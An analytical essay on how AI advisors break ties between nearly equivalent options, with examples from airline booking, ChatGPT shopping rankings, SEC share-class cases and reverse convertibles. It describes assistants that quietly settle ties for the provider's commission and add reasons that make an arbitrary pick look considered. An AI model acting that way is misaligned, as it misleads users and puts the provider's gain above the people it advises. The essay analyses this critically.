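# How AI advisors should break ties between options that are practically equivalent

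## What a practical tie is and where an AI advisor meets one

AI assistants recommend products, compare services and book travel. They often find two or more options that would serve the user equally well, but they still have to put one first. In a *practical tie*, the options differ in value to the user by too little to matter, or by too little for the advisor to detect. The *tie-break rule* is whatever decides between them, whether or not it is stated. This rule deserves study because the company behind the assistant may earn money from only one of the tied options, and the user, who loses little each time, can hardly notice which way the ties go.

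Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a weekday morning flight from Boston to Chicago. Two equally punctual airlines offer flights that leave at eight, land just before ten, and cost $180 with a bag. Only the first airline pays the assistant's maker a commission, which is $6 for each ticket the assistant sells. The assistant recommends that airline. The traveller has no complaint about the flight but can't tell whether the commission influenced the recommendation.

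The *provider* is the company that makes or runs the advisor and may gain from its advice. Often another business, the *operator*, offers the advisor to users under its own instructions, as when a travel agency puts another company's model on its website. The $6 could go to the operator instead. Either company has a *conflict of interest* when it advises the user on the user's behalf and stands to gain from one answer rather than another. The conflict begins when the airline signs the commission agreement, even if the assistant then recommends both airlines equally often. A *lean* is a consistent tendency to settle ties in one party's favour, and it can arise without anyone intending it.

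### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 paper, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, where a difference in preference determines what a person takes, from *picking*, where the person's preferences are symmetrical and no reason favours one option over another. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein finds picking everywhere, from the grocery store to the voting booth. *Opting*, a later essay by Ullmann-Margalit, gives the example of being offered one candy from a bowl of identical candies when you would rather have one than none. She also warns against equating picking with triviality, because the reasons in a serious matter can balance too.

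Buridan's ass is the limiting case of a practical tie. The animal stands exactly midway between two identical piles of hay, has no reason to prefer either, and starves. Later writers used the story to mock the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, who held that the will, faced with equal goods, can only suspend judgement. The usual reply is that the ass has an excellent reason to eat from one of the piles and needs no further reason to eat from a particular one. Reasons narrow the options to the two piles, and something else must settle the choice between them. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes this as a causal process unrelated to reasons. Leibniz thought that perceptions too faint to notice tip the balance. That is a debatable theory of the human will but a fair description of software, because some detail of the data or the code always makes a program rank one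 of two equal flights first.

When people pick for themselves, the cause hardly matters, as when a shopper takes the nearer of two soup cans. But an advisor picks for somebody else, and the traveller may be indifferent between two options when the provider is not. A recommendation that is an arbitrary pick for the traveller can then be a choice made for a reason worth $6 to the provider. The assistant also repeats the same pick for everyone who asks, so a quirk that would average out among a thousand shoppers becomes close to a policy.

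### Equal, nearly equal, and good in different ways

The two flights at $180 are exactly equal in everything the traveller cares about. Exact ties like this occur mostly when several sellers offer the same product at the same price.

More often there is some difference. Suppose the second flight costs $183. Most travellers would not care about the extra $3, so an advisor can reasonably treat the flights as tied. The *indifference band*, written ε, is the largest difference in value that the advisor still treats as a tie. If v(A) and v(B) are the values of two options to the user, they tie when |v(A) − v(B)| ≤ ε. Some differences within the band are real but too small to matter, like the $3. Others may matter but cannot be measured reliably with the available data. For example, if one airline was on time for 81 percent of a few hundred flights and the other for 82 percent, the advisor cannot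 tell from those figures which is more punctual. More research might settle it, but the physicist Edward Fredkin pointed out that the closer two options are, the harder it is to tell them apart and the less there is to gain by doing so.

The band should reflect what the user considers negligible, since $3 may matter to one user and not to another. A provider that sets a wide band creates more ties, and so more chances to settle them as it prefers. Two options that each tie with a third do not necessarily tie with each other. With ε at $5, a fare of $180 ties with $184, and $184 ties with $188, but $180 does not tie with $188. An advisor that moved from one tied option to the next could therefore end up at a plainly worse fare through steps that each looked negligible. To avoid this, it should compare every option with the best one and treat only those within ε of it as tied.

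In another case, a traveller chooses between a nonstop flight at six in the morning for $250 and a flight at nine for $180 that stops once and takes two and a half hours longer. The traveller knows all this, thinks it over and finds neither better. Ruth Chang (2002) argued in *The possibility of parity* that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equally good. Chang's example compared a career in accounting with one in skydiving.

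People may have no preference between two options whether the options are equal or on a par. One way to tell the difference is to improve one option slightly and see whether it is now better than the other. In *Hard Choices* Chang applies this test to desserts. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier, then tries the pie with whipped cream, which improves it. If the sorbet and the plain pie were equally tasty, the improved pie would have to be tastier than the sorbet. If the diner still finds neither tastier, the original desserts were not equal. Similarly, a $12 discount on one of the two identical eight o'clock flights would decide between them, but the same discount on the six o'clock nonstop may bring the traveller no closer to a decision, even though they would rather pay $238 than $250 for that seat.

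The indifference band can make the test misleading. If one of the eight o'clock flights becomes a dollar cheaper, a traveller who ignores small change stays indifferent, which looks like parity but isn't. Chang recommends enlarging any improvement that falls within the margin of error. An advisor with a known band needs a somewhat larger improvement than that, because option A might tie with B while being worse by the full ε. An improvement of δ then lifts A above B by δ − ε, which exceeds the band only if δ is greater than 2ε. With ε at $5, a $12 discount is enough to break any tie that the band alone produced.

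Not everyone accepts that parity is a distinct relation. On one rival view, the traveller does not know which flight is better; on another, associated with John Broome, it is indeterminate which is better. Chang answers the first view by arguing that people have authority over some questions, such as which dessert tastes better to them right now, and that the test gives the same result there. This is less convincing for flights, where the traveller may misjudge how tiring a six o'clock start will be. The test also cannot distinguish parity from incomparability, since a small improvement may fail to settle the choice in either case. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, makes this objection to Joshua Gert's attempt to define parity in similar terms. An advisor does not need to resolve most of this dispute. In the flight case, it needs to know how this particular traveller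 weighs hours and sleep against money, and it can ask.

Chang and Wang disagree about whether the advisor *must* ask. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, allows a machine to flip a coin when it faces uncertainty or incomparable options, but holds that being on a par is never enough by itself to permit a coin flip; the machine should recognise the hard choice and bring in a human. To Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, arbitrary picking seems fine for a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but unfitting for Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang seems closer to the truth for everyday purchases, since an assistant that consulted the user over every such choice would be of little use. Still, options on a par are not a practical tie. The dawn nonstop and the cheaper connection differ in ways the traveller will notice, and an advisor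 that treats them as equal gives the provider a say in something that matters.

Many systems would do that, because they reduce each option to one score. One score can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so, as Wang argues, such software cannot represent parity. Wang suggests scoring the options several times with slightly different but reasonable weights, and treating the choice as hard if the rankings differ. Suppose one set of weights values the traveller's time at $20 an hour and another at $40. The connection saves $70 but takes two and a half hours longer, so it comes out $20 ahead on the first weighting and $30 behind on the second. With a $12 discount on the nonstop, the two weightings still favour different flights, as the small-improvement test requires. With a $30 discount, both favour the nonstop. Conversational models can readily write that a choice is difficult,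 but Wang doubts that the writing reflects any weighing of the options.

### Where the tie-break happens

An AI advisor typically gathers candidates, filters them, scores them, settles any remaining ties, and then words an answer or acts. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey of recommender systems that use language-model agents, lists generating, filtering and reranking candidates among these agents' tasks. A tie can end at any step, but the user sees only the final answer or action.

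Gathering is the least visible stage. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the system keeps every item whose computed similarity to the user's profile reaches a threshold τ. If τ is 0.8 and two equally good flights score 0.801 and 0.799, the system drops the second and no later step can restore it. The choice of data source has a larger effect. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) give the example of an agent that queries Expedia rather than Booking.com, a choice the user doesn't see and that determines which options the agent will compare. A search engine that demotes a rival still leaves it somewhere on the page, but here the rival is absent. If the assistant gets its fares from a site that doesn't carry the second airline, a log of the scoring step will show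 only the first flight.

A filter can have the same effect even when the reason given for it is sensible. Showing only flights the user can book inside the app saves the user trouble, but it may also leave only airlines that pay.

At the scoring step, even a very small weight on commission decides every exact tie in favor of the option that pays more. Let the score be v(i) + λc(i), where c(i) is the commission on option i and λ is 0.01. The first airline's $6 commission then adds the equivalent of six cents. That will never overturn a $3 difference in fare, so an auditor who looks for cases where the assistant recommended a clearly worse flight will find none.

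When the scores are equal, a program still has to list the flights in some order, and many sorting routines leave equal items in the order in which they arrived. The order of the airline data then breaks the tie, though perhaps no programmer ever thought of it as a rule. Whoever controls that order controls the outcome. On shopping sites this is the platform, and *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents on sites whose interests diverge from the buyer's, notes that default ordering determines what a shopper inspects first. After picking the first flight, a model may add that the flight boards a few minutes earlier, which makes an arbitrary pick look to the traveller like a reasoned choice.

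A chatbot that answers from a single prompt may have no separate steps. *The Future is Agentic* (2025) classes such a system as a generator or ranker rather than an agent. One run of the model produces the candidates, their weights and the pick, and tendencies left over from training take the place of a tie-break rule. This makes blame harder to assign. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the probability of recommending a product with the commercial intervention and the probability without it. Even for a tie, the probability without the intervention need not be one half. If the assistant names the first airline 80 percent of the time both with and without the commission, the commission has had no influence by this measure, even though the assistant favors that airline and the provider earns commissions from it.

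ChatGPT's shopping results are a real example. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, which let users buy within the chat, and OpenAI charged merchants a fee on completed purchases. OpenAI stated that products with the feature got no preference in its results. But when several merchants sold the *same* product, ChatGPT ranked them by availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether Instant Checkout was enabled. The same shoe at the same price from two shops is nearly an exact tie, and a feature that earned OpenAI a fee could decide it. OpenAI's stated aim was a better experience for the user, and fewer checkout steps are a real benefit, so perhaps some of these cases were not ties. The ranking alone cannot show whether OpenAI was motivated by that benefit or by the fee. In *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (March 2026),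 OpenAI announced that merchants could use their own checkouts, and the help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* no longer lists Instant Checkout among its example factors for ranking merchants. The page gives no rule for ranking two resellers who match on all the remaining factors.

### Showing a list and making the purchase

An advisor that shows a list decides the order and lets the user choose. The order matters a good deal, but a traveller can still see the second flight at $180 and take it if they have points with that airline. An assistant that names a single flight and waits for approval gives the traveller less choice, since they can refuse the flight but have nothing to compare it with. Instant Checkout asked users to confirm each step in this way.

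An agent that buys on instruction ("get me to Chicago before ten") leaves the traveller no chance to choose once it has paid. It is also likely to break several ties, over the booking site, the airline, the fare class and perhaps the travel insurance, and each choice may earn a commission. The traveller receives a confirmation for one flight and does not learn that there was a tie unless the agent reports the alternatives.

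## What it costs to let ties go to the provider

A company whose assistant settles every tie in the company's favour has a respectable defence. The traveller going from Boston to Chicago is indifferent between the two $180 flights and equally well off on either, but the provider earns $6 from one and nothing from the other. Tossing a coin would lose the provider that $6 half the time without helping the traveller. Economists call a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, and refusing one seems perverse.

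The obvious objections are weak. The second airline loses a sale, but one of the two must lose it under any rule, and neither was entitled to it. The traveller may dislike the commission, but commissions can pay for a free assistant, which benefits the traveller too. The company can also disclose the rule. If recommending one of two tied flights is mere picking, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, the traveller has no reason to want the other flight instead.

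All of this is correct for one purchase at fixed prices, but problems arise when companies set their prices knowing how the assistant will break ties.

### The cost while prices stay fixed

Suppose the two flights cost the same and look equal to the advisor, but differ in something it can't measure, such as how quiet the cabin is. Let D be the value to the user of the provider's option minus the value of the other option. D is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε.

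If an advisor always picks the provider's option, the user loses nothing when D is positive. When D is negative, which happens half the time, the user misses a rival that is better by ε/2 on average, so the average loss across all ties is ε/4. If the advisor tosses a coin instead, the average loss is also ε/4, because it picks the worse option half the time, whatever D is, and the two options differ by ε/2 on average. Every rule that ignores D has the same average loss, including alphabetical order and a rule that always favours the rival.

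With ε at $5, the loss is $1.25 a purchase. If assistants settle 200 million tied purchases a year (an illustrative figure), users lose $250 million a year under either rule. Only better information about the flights would recover that money. The harmlessness argument therefore holds as long as prices don't change.

### Raising the price within the band

If the provider now raises its price by ε, its flight looks $5 worse than the rival's. That difference is at the edge of the band, so the advisor still treats the two as tied. The flight keeps every recommendation under a provider-favouring rule, half of them under a coin toss, and none if the advisor gives ties to the cheaper option.

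The price rise also changes what a recommendation costs the user. The provider's flight is now worth D − ε more than its rival. Because D − ε is never positive, the rival is always at least as good, and on average it is $5 better. The table measures each loss against the better of the two options on offer. When prices are equal, a lowest-price rule needs a second rule to choose between the flights, and any second rule that ignores D gives the same $1.25 loss.

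| Tie-break rule | Average loss at equal prices | Provider's share of ties after the $5 rise | Average loss after the rise | Yearly loss after the rise, 200 million purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's option | $1.25 | all | $5.00 | $1 billion |
| Coin toss | $1.25 | half | $2.50 | $500 million |
| Lowest price | $1.25 | none | $0 | $0 |

A rule that favours the provider therefore costs users $250 million a year at the provider's current price and $1 billion if the provider raises it. It has little reason not to, since it can charge $5 more without losing any recommendations.

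The price rise moves money from users to the provider, so the only net loss is still the $250 million of missed quality, the same as with a coin flip. A defender could point this out, and it may satisfy an economist who adds up everyone's gains. But users still lose money, contrary to the original claim that nobody loses, and this is an odd defence for an advisor that is supposed to act for the user.

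The provider often doesn't set the fare. In the commission case, the airline raises it, and the provider can then ask for a larger commission. How the two companies split the $5 makes no difference to the traveller.

Competition doesn't remove the $5 either, because the band works like a tariff on every other seller's product. Suppose both sellers have the same costs and the rival cuts its price to cost. The provider can still charge $5 more and win every tie. To make a sale, the rival would have to undercut the provider by more than $5, which would mean selling at a loss.

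Breaking ties with a coin toss helps only somewhat, because a seller that raises its price by $5 still gets half the ties. Small price rises are therefore still profitable for both sellers. Suppose the rival earns a margin of m dollars on each sale. Undercutting it by slightly more than $5 brings a margin of about m − 5 on every sale that would have been tied, while pricing $5 above it brings m + 5 on half of them. Undercutting earns more only if m is more than $15, so below that each seller would rather be the more expensive one.

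Models of AI shopping give some support to the idea that sellers react to an advisor's rule. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), which studies AI buyers facing two competing sellers, argues that a buying procedure that does well on a fixed set of offers may meet quite different offers once it becomes part of a market. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) modelled an assistant that ignores commissions and shows each shopper the two products out of three that are best for that shopper. Adding this assistant still changed prices. On a platform that hosts the high-quality and low-quality products, both prices fell compared with a market without the assistant. When the platform hosts the high-quality and middle-quality products instead, both prices could rise, because the maker of the middle product sometimes earned more by giving up on thrifty shoppers than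 by cutting the single price it charged everyone.

So honest ranking doesn't guarantee low prices. These results are theoretical and don't show how large a tie-break rule's effect would be in a real market. But they make it risky to call a rule harmless based on prices that sellers set under a different rule.

### How negligible differences add up

Even an honest tolerance can become expensive over repeated purchases, because indifference within a band isn't transitive, as the fares of $180, $184 and $188 showed. Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, but Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that this would require people to tell utilities apart perfectly. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example of a drinker who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with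 five. In a row of 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, the drinker is indifferent between any cup and its neighbour but prefers the first to the last.

Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. Suzuki's definition has three conditions. First, no option is better than itself. Second, if w is better than x and y is better than z, then w is better than z or y is better than x. Third, if w is better than x and x is better than y, then any other option z is worse than w or better than y, so z cannot tie with both w and y. For a finite set of options, a preference is a semiorder if and only if one can give each option a value v and find a threshold ε, which is the indifference band, such that x is better than y exactly when v(x) > v(y) + ε.

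An advisor that compares every flight on today's list with the best one avoids this drift within a single search, but it can still drift over the years. Suppose an assistant renews a customer's annual insurance policy and treats a 1 percent difference in price as negligible. Each year the provider raises the price by 1 percent, and the assistant compares the new price only with the previous year's, so it renews. After twenty renewals the price is 22 percent higher (1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22). A policy that began at $500 now costs $610, and over the twenty years the customer has paid about $1,120 more than at a steady $500.

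No single renewal broke the assistant's own standard. What went wrong is that it used the tolerance twenty times over. If it had compared each renewal with the best policy then on sale, and a rival still charged $500, it would have switched at the second renewal, when the price reached $510. (General inflation would excuse some of the increase, but then the rival's price would be rising as well.)

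Tolerances can also add up within one purchase. If an agent breaks four ties while booking a trip, each between options that differ by up to $5, it can add as much as $20 to the price.

### The incentive to widen the band

So far we have taken ε as given, but in practice the provider often sets it, and a wider band is worth more to the provider. Suppose an assistant handles 2 billion purchases a year, and the difference in value between the provider's option and the best rival is spread evenly from −$50 to $50. A $5 band includes a tenth of the purchases, which is the 200 million used above. A $10 band includes 400 million and also doubles the average loss per purchase, to $2.50. Users' yearly loss grows with the square of ε, so it rises from $250 million to $1 billion even before any prices change.

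A wider band for what counts as a tie is easy to defend, because quality ratings are noisy and many people don't care about small sums. The band also partly reflects what the advisor can't measure, so a provider that benefits from ties gains by not measuring. For example, an assistant that never checks which airline is more punctual will treat more flights as tied.

The band can also raise prices for people who were never near a tie, because sellers often charge everyone the same. In the example with 2 billion purchases, an accurate advisor with no band would recommend the provider's option half the time, whenever it was better. With a $5 band in its favour, the provider can raise its price by $5 and keep the same customers. A flight that was $1 better than the rival's for a traveller is now $4 worse, which the advisor treats as a tie, so it still recommends the provider's flight. A flight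 that was $1 worse is now $6 worse, so the advisor still recommends the rival's. Each of the provider's customers pays $5 more, which comes to $5 billion a year on a billion sales.

Rivals have no good response. A coin flip would give them 100 million of the 200 million ties, and the provider's rule gives them none. They can cut their prices by more than $5 if their margins allow it. They can also pay a commission, but if both airlines pay $6, they are tied again and every ticket costs $6 more to sell, some of which will probably be added to the fare. Or they can leave the market, which could raise later prices, because the provider can charge at most ε more than its closest rival for the same thing, and the next-closest rival may be much more expensive.

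Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with six sellers of differing quality, where the platform could weight sellers' bids when ranking their products. The shopper was an equation tuned to published measurements of how strongly language models favour items near the top of a list. When the platform learned by trial and error what paid best, it weighted bids heavily, and consumer surplus (quality minus price) fell by 27 percent compared with ranking by quality. When the sellers also learned, adjusting their bids and descriptions, it fell by 37.1 percent.

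Affonso found that sellers' adjustments helped consumers slightly when the weight on bids was fixed at 0.67 or less, on a scale where 1 means that quality counts for nothing, and did great harm only at 1. This is somewhat reassuring for a provider, because using commission only to break ties gives it much less influence than a weight of 0.67 does. But these results leave out any harm the weighting does before sellers adjust, and Affonso tested no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the point at which the harm begins is unknown. A provider's promise to keep the weight low also offers little assurance without some check on it, given what the simulated platform learned to do when it could choose.

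### What a biased advisor can still tell the user

A lean also makes the advice less informative, at least to users who know about it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who knows something a decision-maker doesn't and sends a message about it. In this setting, which economists call cheap talk, the message costs nothing to send and the decision-maker can't verify it. They proved that an expert with somewhat different interests will, in equilibrium, report only which of several intervals contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

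*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard version. The truth is a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The user wants to take an action equal to ω, the advisor wants the action to be ω + b, and each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they want. Suppose a traveller asks how much extra it is worth paying for a more comfortable flight on the airline that pays the commission. The answer is between $0 and $100. The traveller wants a limit equal to the true figure and the provider wants it $5 higher, so b is 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1.

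Exact figures can't work here. If the traveller believed them, the assistant would say $45 when the truth was $40. The traveller would learn to subtract $5, and the assistant would then have a reason to add more. Exaggeration stops helping the provider only when the next available claim is too far away. If the assistant could say only "$40" or "$60" and the truth was $40, it would be honest, because the honest claim would leave the limit $5 below what the provider wants, while the false one would put it $15 above. Two claims can stay distinct only if they lead to limits at least 2b apart, which is $10 here.

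In equilibrium each message covers an interval of true values, and the traveller sets the limit at the interval's midpoint. At the border between two intervals the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would misreport values close to the border. The provider's preferred limit, which is b above the border, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. That makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length ℓ, then N intervals have a total length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b. The total has to be 1 and ℓ has to be positive, so N messages are possible only if

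2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the assistant can use at most three. The messages cover roughly $0 to $13, $13 to $47 and $47 to $100, and the traveller responds with limits of about $7, $30 and $73. A bias of $1 would allow up to seven messages and a bias of $12 only two. At $25 or more, the traveller learns nothing. Three is only a maximum, and Dean (2017) points out in *Cheap Talk* that there is always another equilibrium in which the user ignores the advisor altogether.

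This assistant loses credibility on fine distinctions first, because even a small exaggeration can blur them. That makes it hard to trust when it calls two flights practically equal, since that is a claim about a small difference. It can't credibly distinguish a flight worth nothing extra from one worth $10 extra. It is vaguest at the top of the scale, where its strongest endorsement covers more than half the range.

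This hurts the provider too. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on cheap talk show that, with losses of this kind, the expert's expected loss is the user's plus b², so both sides prefer more informative advice. In the example, the traveller's limit misses the true value by about $12.60 (root mean square) and the provider's preferred limit by about $13.60. If the provider could commit to giving exact figures and the traveller trusted them, the traveller's error would disappear and the provider's would shrink to $5, so offering a credibly neutral assistant could be good for business.

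How far this applies to real assistants is debatable. The theory applies only if users know about the bias, and a traveller who believes the figures sets every limit $5 too high. Language models may also reveal more than the theory predicts. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues put them in the advisor's place, the models mostly stated the true value plus the bias. A provider could also object that its assistant favours the provider only in ties and reports larger differences accurately. If users could verify that, they would lose information only about ties. But a traveller who sees one recommendation can't tell whether the assistant favours the provider only when options are within $5 of each other or whenever they are within $15.

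### Where the argument still holds

The argument that letting ties go to the provider is harmless still holds where the seller can't respond to the rule. German law requires shops to sell new books at the publisher's price. Even if an assistant always sends buyers to the shop that pays it a commission, that shop can't charge them more. If delivery and service are also the same, the buyer is no worse off than with a coin toss.

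Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that handing a decision to a better-informed but biased agent is better than asking for its advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to one's own uncertainty. In the traveller's case, the limit is off by about $12.60 with advice but would be off by only $5 if the provider set it. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the outcome worse unless the conflict is extreme, which weakens the case for relying on an approval step to protect users. These results are probably the best argument for a purchasing agent with a small lean. But the argument depends on the lean staying small, and a provider that can raise prices and widen the band can make it larger after users have handed over the decision.

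A long relationship might limit how far the advisor favours the provider. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses repeated advice in the same kind of model and finds that the expert can be fully truthful if the user concedes part of the bias, and never more than half of it. The traveller would then set each limit at most $2.50 too high in return for exact information. But the user has to be able to withhold that concession when the expert cheats, and someone who sees one tied flight at a time is unlikely to notice the cheating.

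A provider that believes its rule harms nobody could also share the commission with the traveller. If it gave back $3 of the $6, the flight that pays the commission would be cheaper, and a lowest-price rule would choose it without favouring the provider.

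## Investment advisors and products that are almost the same

Finance offers cleaner examples than air travel, because two shares in a mutual fund can differ only in their fees. A fund company often sells the same portfolio in several *share classes*. In the United States, some classes carry a 12b-1 fee, a recurring charge taken from the fund's assets that can go to the firm that recommended the fund. Suppose the fee is 0.25 percent a year and the portfolio would otherwise grow by 6 percent a year. Over twenty years, $100,000 becomes about $320,700 in a class without the fee and $305,900 in a class with it.

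The cheaper class is better for anyone who can buy it on the same terms, so the two classes are not, strictly speaking, practically equivalent. But a client who sees only the fund's name can't tell them apart, and the advisor decides which one the client gets.

### One portfolio at two prices

Many advisors chose the more expensive class. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had been bringing cases over this since at least 2013, and in February 2018 it offered not to fine firms that reported themselves, repaid their clients and corrected their disclosures. The SEC (2019) settled with the first 79 firms in March 2019, and they returned more than $125 million, an average of about $1.6 million each. By the end of September 95 firms had settled, and when the SEC (2020) announced the last cases the following April, the total returned had passed $139 million. Two firms that could have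 reported themselves but didn't had to pay fines as well. One of them, Mid Atlantic Financial Management, gave up about $1 million in fees and interest and paid a $300,000 fine.

The SEC brought these cases on the grounds that the firms had not properly disclosed to clients that they would choose a more expensive class when a cheaper one was available, or that the extra fee went to the advisor's own firm or staff. The settlements also required firms to consider moving existing clients to the cheaper class. The first 79 firms neither admitted nor denied the findings. The cases don't establish how many advisors chose the more expensive class for its fee and how many never checked for a cheaper one.

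Commonwealth Equity Services was one of the 79, but it fought a related case over a different payment. The broker that carried out its trades collected money from fund companies and, from 2014, gave Commonwealth 80 percent of what it received from certain funds. Commonwealth's advisors, about 2,300 of them, didn't know which share classes produced this income, and their own pay didn't depend on it. But they could use a list of recommended funds and model portfolios that Commonwealth drew up. An honest advisor who picked from that list could therefore pass on a bias that someone else had built into it.

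Experts disagree about whether the list was biased. An SEC expert examined the ten fund families that paid Commonwealth the most through one program, and estimated that over 80 percent of the revenue from them came from share classes with a cheaper alternative. Commonwealth's expert replied that the ten families were not representative and that many of the cheaper classes would have paid Commonwealth as much or more. If those classes would have paid as much or more, the payments can't explain why clients weren't in them.

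The advisors' testimony shows how people set an indifference band in practice. David Bucholtz bought one class of the PIMCO Income Fund knowing that another had yearly expenses 10 basis points lower (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The cheaper class had a fee for each purchase, and he wasn't sure how long he would hold the fund. But he would not accept a third class that cost 24 basis points more than his. Another advisor, whose firm held that third class for about three years, testified that he hadn't known the cheaper ones existed.

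Ten basis points come to $10 a year on $10,000 and $100 a year on $100,000. Commonwealth's expert used a charge of $24 a trade as an example. The smaller investor would need almost two and a half years of lower fees to recover one charge, and the larger investor about three months. So the two classes might be tied for one client and clearly different for another.

The courts also disagreed about when a conflict of interest matters to clients. A trial judge held that potential conflicts always do and ordered Commonwealth to pay about $93 million. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit threw out that judgment, holding that a jury should decide whether fuller disclosure would have mattered to a reasonable investor. The court noted that the SEC had in many ways assumed that Commonwealth's more than 319,000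 investors were in the same position. The law firm Foley & Lardner thought the ruling cast doubt on the basis of the whole share-class initiative, as it wrote in *First Circuit’s Reversal of Summary Judgment Clarifies Materiality Standard for Advisory Conflicts*. The case ended in March 2026 with a $5 million penalty and no admission, according to the SEC's *Commonwealth Equity Services, LLC d/b/a Commonwealth Financial Network* (2026).

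### When the worse bond pays the broker more

Trading charges can sometimes justify a more expensive share class, but they can't justify the sales of reverse convertibles that *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) examines. A *reverse convertible* is a short-term bond that pays a high fixed rate of interest, but the issuer can repay the investor in a company's shares rather than cash if the share price falls below a set level. A few terms describe each bond completely, so Egan could find pairs that were identical except for the interest rate. The data cover one-year bonds issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012. The issuing bank pays the broker's commission, so customers have no reason to prefer a bond with a high commission.

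On June 30, 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two bonds linked to Microsoft's share price. Both cost the same, and if Microsoft ever closed below $22.68, both would repay 35.27 shares for every $1,000 invested. One paid 11.25 percent interest and the other 9 percent. An earlier draft of *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014) reports that customers bought more than ten times as much of the 9 percent bond. JPMorgan paid brokers a 3.09 percent commission for selling that bond and 2.15 percent for selling the better one.

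On a $10,000 purchase of the worse bond, the customer therefore got $225 less in interest and the broker got $94 more in commission. JPMorgan, which paid both, came out $131 ahead.

The draft identifies more than a hundred bonds in such pairs. When both versions were on sale, customers bought 16 percent more of the worse one in total, and brokers earned a commission 1.12 percentage points higher on it. Customers could have raised their risk-adjusted returns by an average of 1.6 percentage points by buying the better one. If they had been searching at random, the better bonds should have sold more. The sales figures don't record what brokers told customers, but commissions are the most natural explanation for why the worse bonds sold more. The buyers may not have been especially naive. Egan notes that reverse convertibles typically go to households with incomes over $100,000.

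Egan also modelled how customers and brokers search for bonds. According to a summary of the published article by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2020), letting customers search at random without brokers would raise their returns by only 5 to 21 basis points, while making brokers show the best available bond would raise them by 95 to 120. So brokers' knowledge of the market is worth a lot to customers if brokers use it for them. The estimates hold the set of bonds fixed, but banks would probably issue different ones if brokers stopped selling the worse versions.

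### Choosing without an advisor

Perhaps investors could protect themselves by checking the fees. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2010), in *Why Does the Law of One Price Fail?*, tested this with 730 people: Harvard staff, Wharton MBA students and Harvard college students. Each divided a hypothetical $10,000 among four real S&P 500 index funds. Funds that track the same index earn nearly the same return before fees, and the participants dealt only with the researchers, so no fund offered them better service and the sensible choice was to put everything in the cheapest one. For the students, the fees on $10,000 ranged from about $309 to about $589.

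The participants had some reason to care, because the researchers promised each staff member any gain that the chosen portfolio made over the following month, and gave one randomly chosen student a full year's gain. Even so, almost nobody minimised fees. Among those who received only the funds' official prospectuses, staff paid 2.01 percentage points more in fees than necessary, MBA students 1.12 and college students 1.22. Other participants also received a one-page list of the fees, which helped a little, but 81 percent of the MBA students and 90 percent of the others in this group still did not choose the lowest-cost portfolio.

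Many participants chose funds by their past returns. The prospectuses mostly gave each fund's average return since it began, and the funds had begun at different times, so differences in these figures mostly reflected how the stock market had done since each launch. Choi and colleagues deliberately picked funds whose fees were higher when their reported returns were higher, so participants might have done better with an ordinary selection of funds. But investors also buy expensive index funds in the real market. In 2007, retail investors in S&P 500 index funds paid $206 million more in yearly expenses than they would have paid in the cheapest fund.

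The experiment also suggests how an advisor could make a bad tie-break look good. It could recommend the more expensive of two index funds and truthfully mention its higher return since launch. Choi and colleagues found that the investors who paid the most were less confident in their choices and more likely to expect to change them after professional advice, so they might be especially receptive to such a recommendation.

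### How robo-advisors earn money

A *robo-advisor* is a program that builds and manages an investment portfolio. It usually asks about the client's goals and tolerance for losses, assigns a level of risk, and divides the money among stocks, bonds and cash. Then it picks a fund for each category and trades when the mix drifts too far from the plan. Many robo-advisors charge a yearly percentage of the client's assets, which gives the company no reason to prefer one fund to another, but other kinds of income depend on what the program decides.

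A company that runs its own funds earns more when its AI advisor picks them. If the company's fund and a rival's track the same index at the same cost, the two are almost exactly tied, and the company can later raise its fund's fee by an amount small enough that the advisor still treats them as equivalent. An extra 0.02 percent a year on $10 billion of client money brings the company $2 million and costs a client with $10,000 invested $2.

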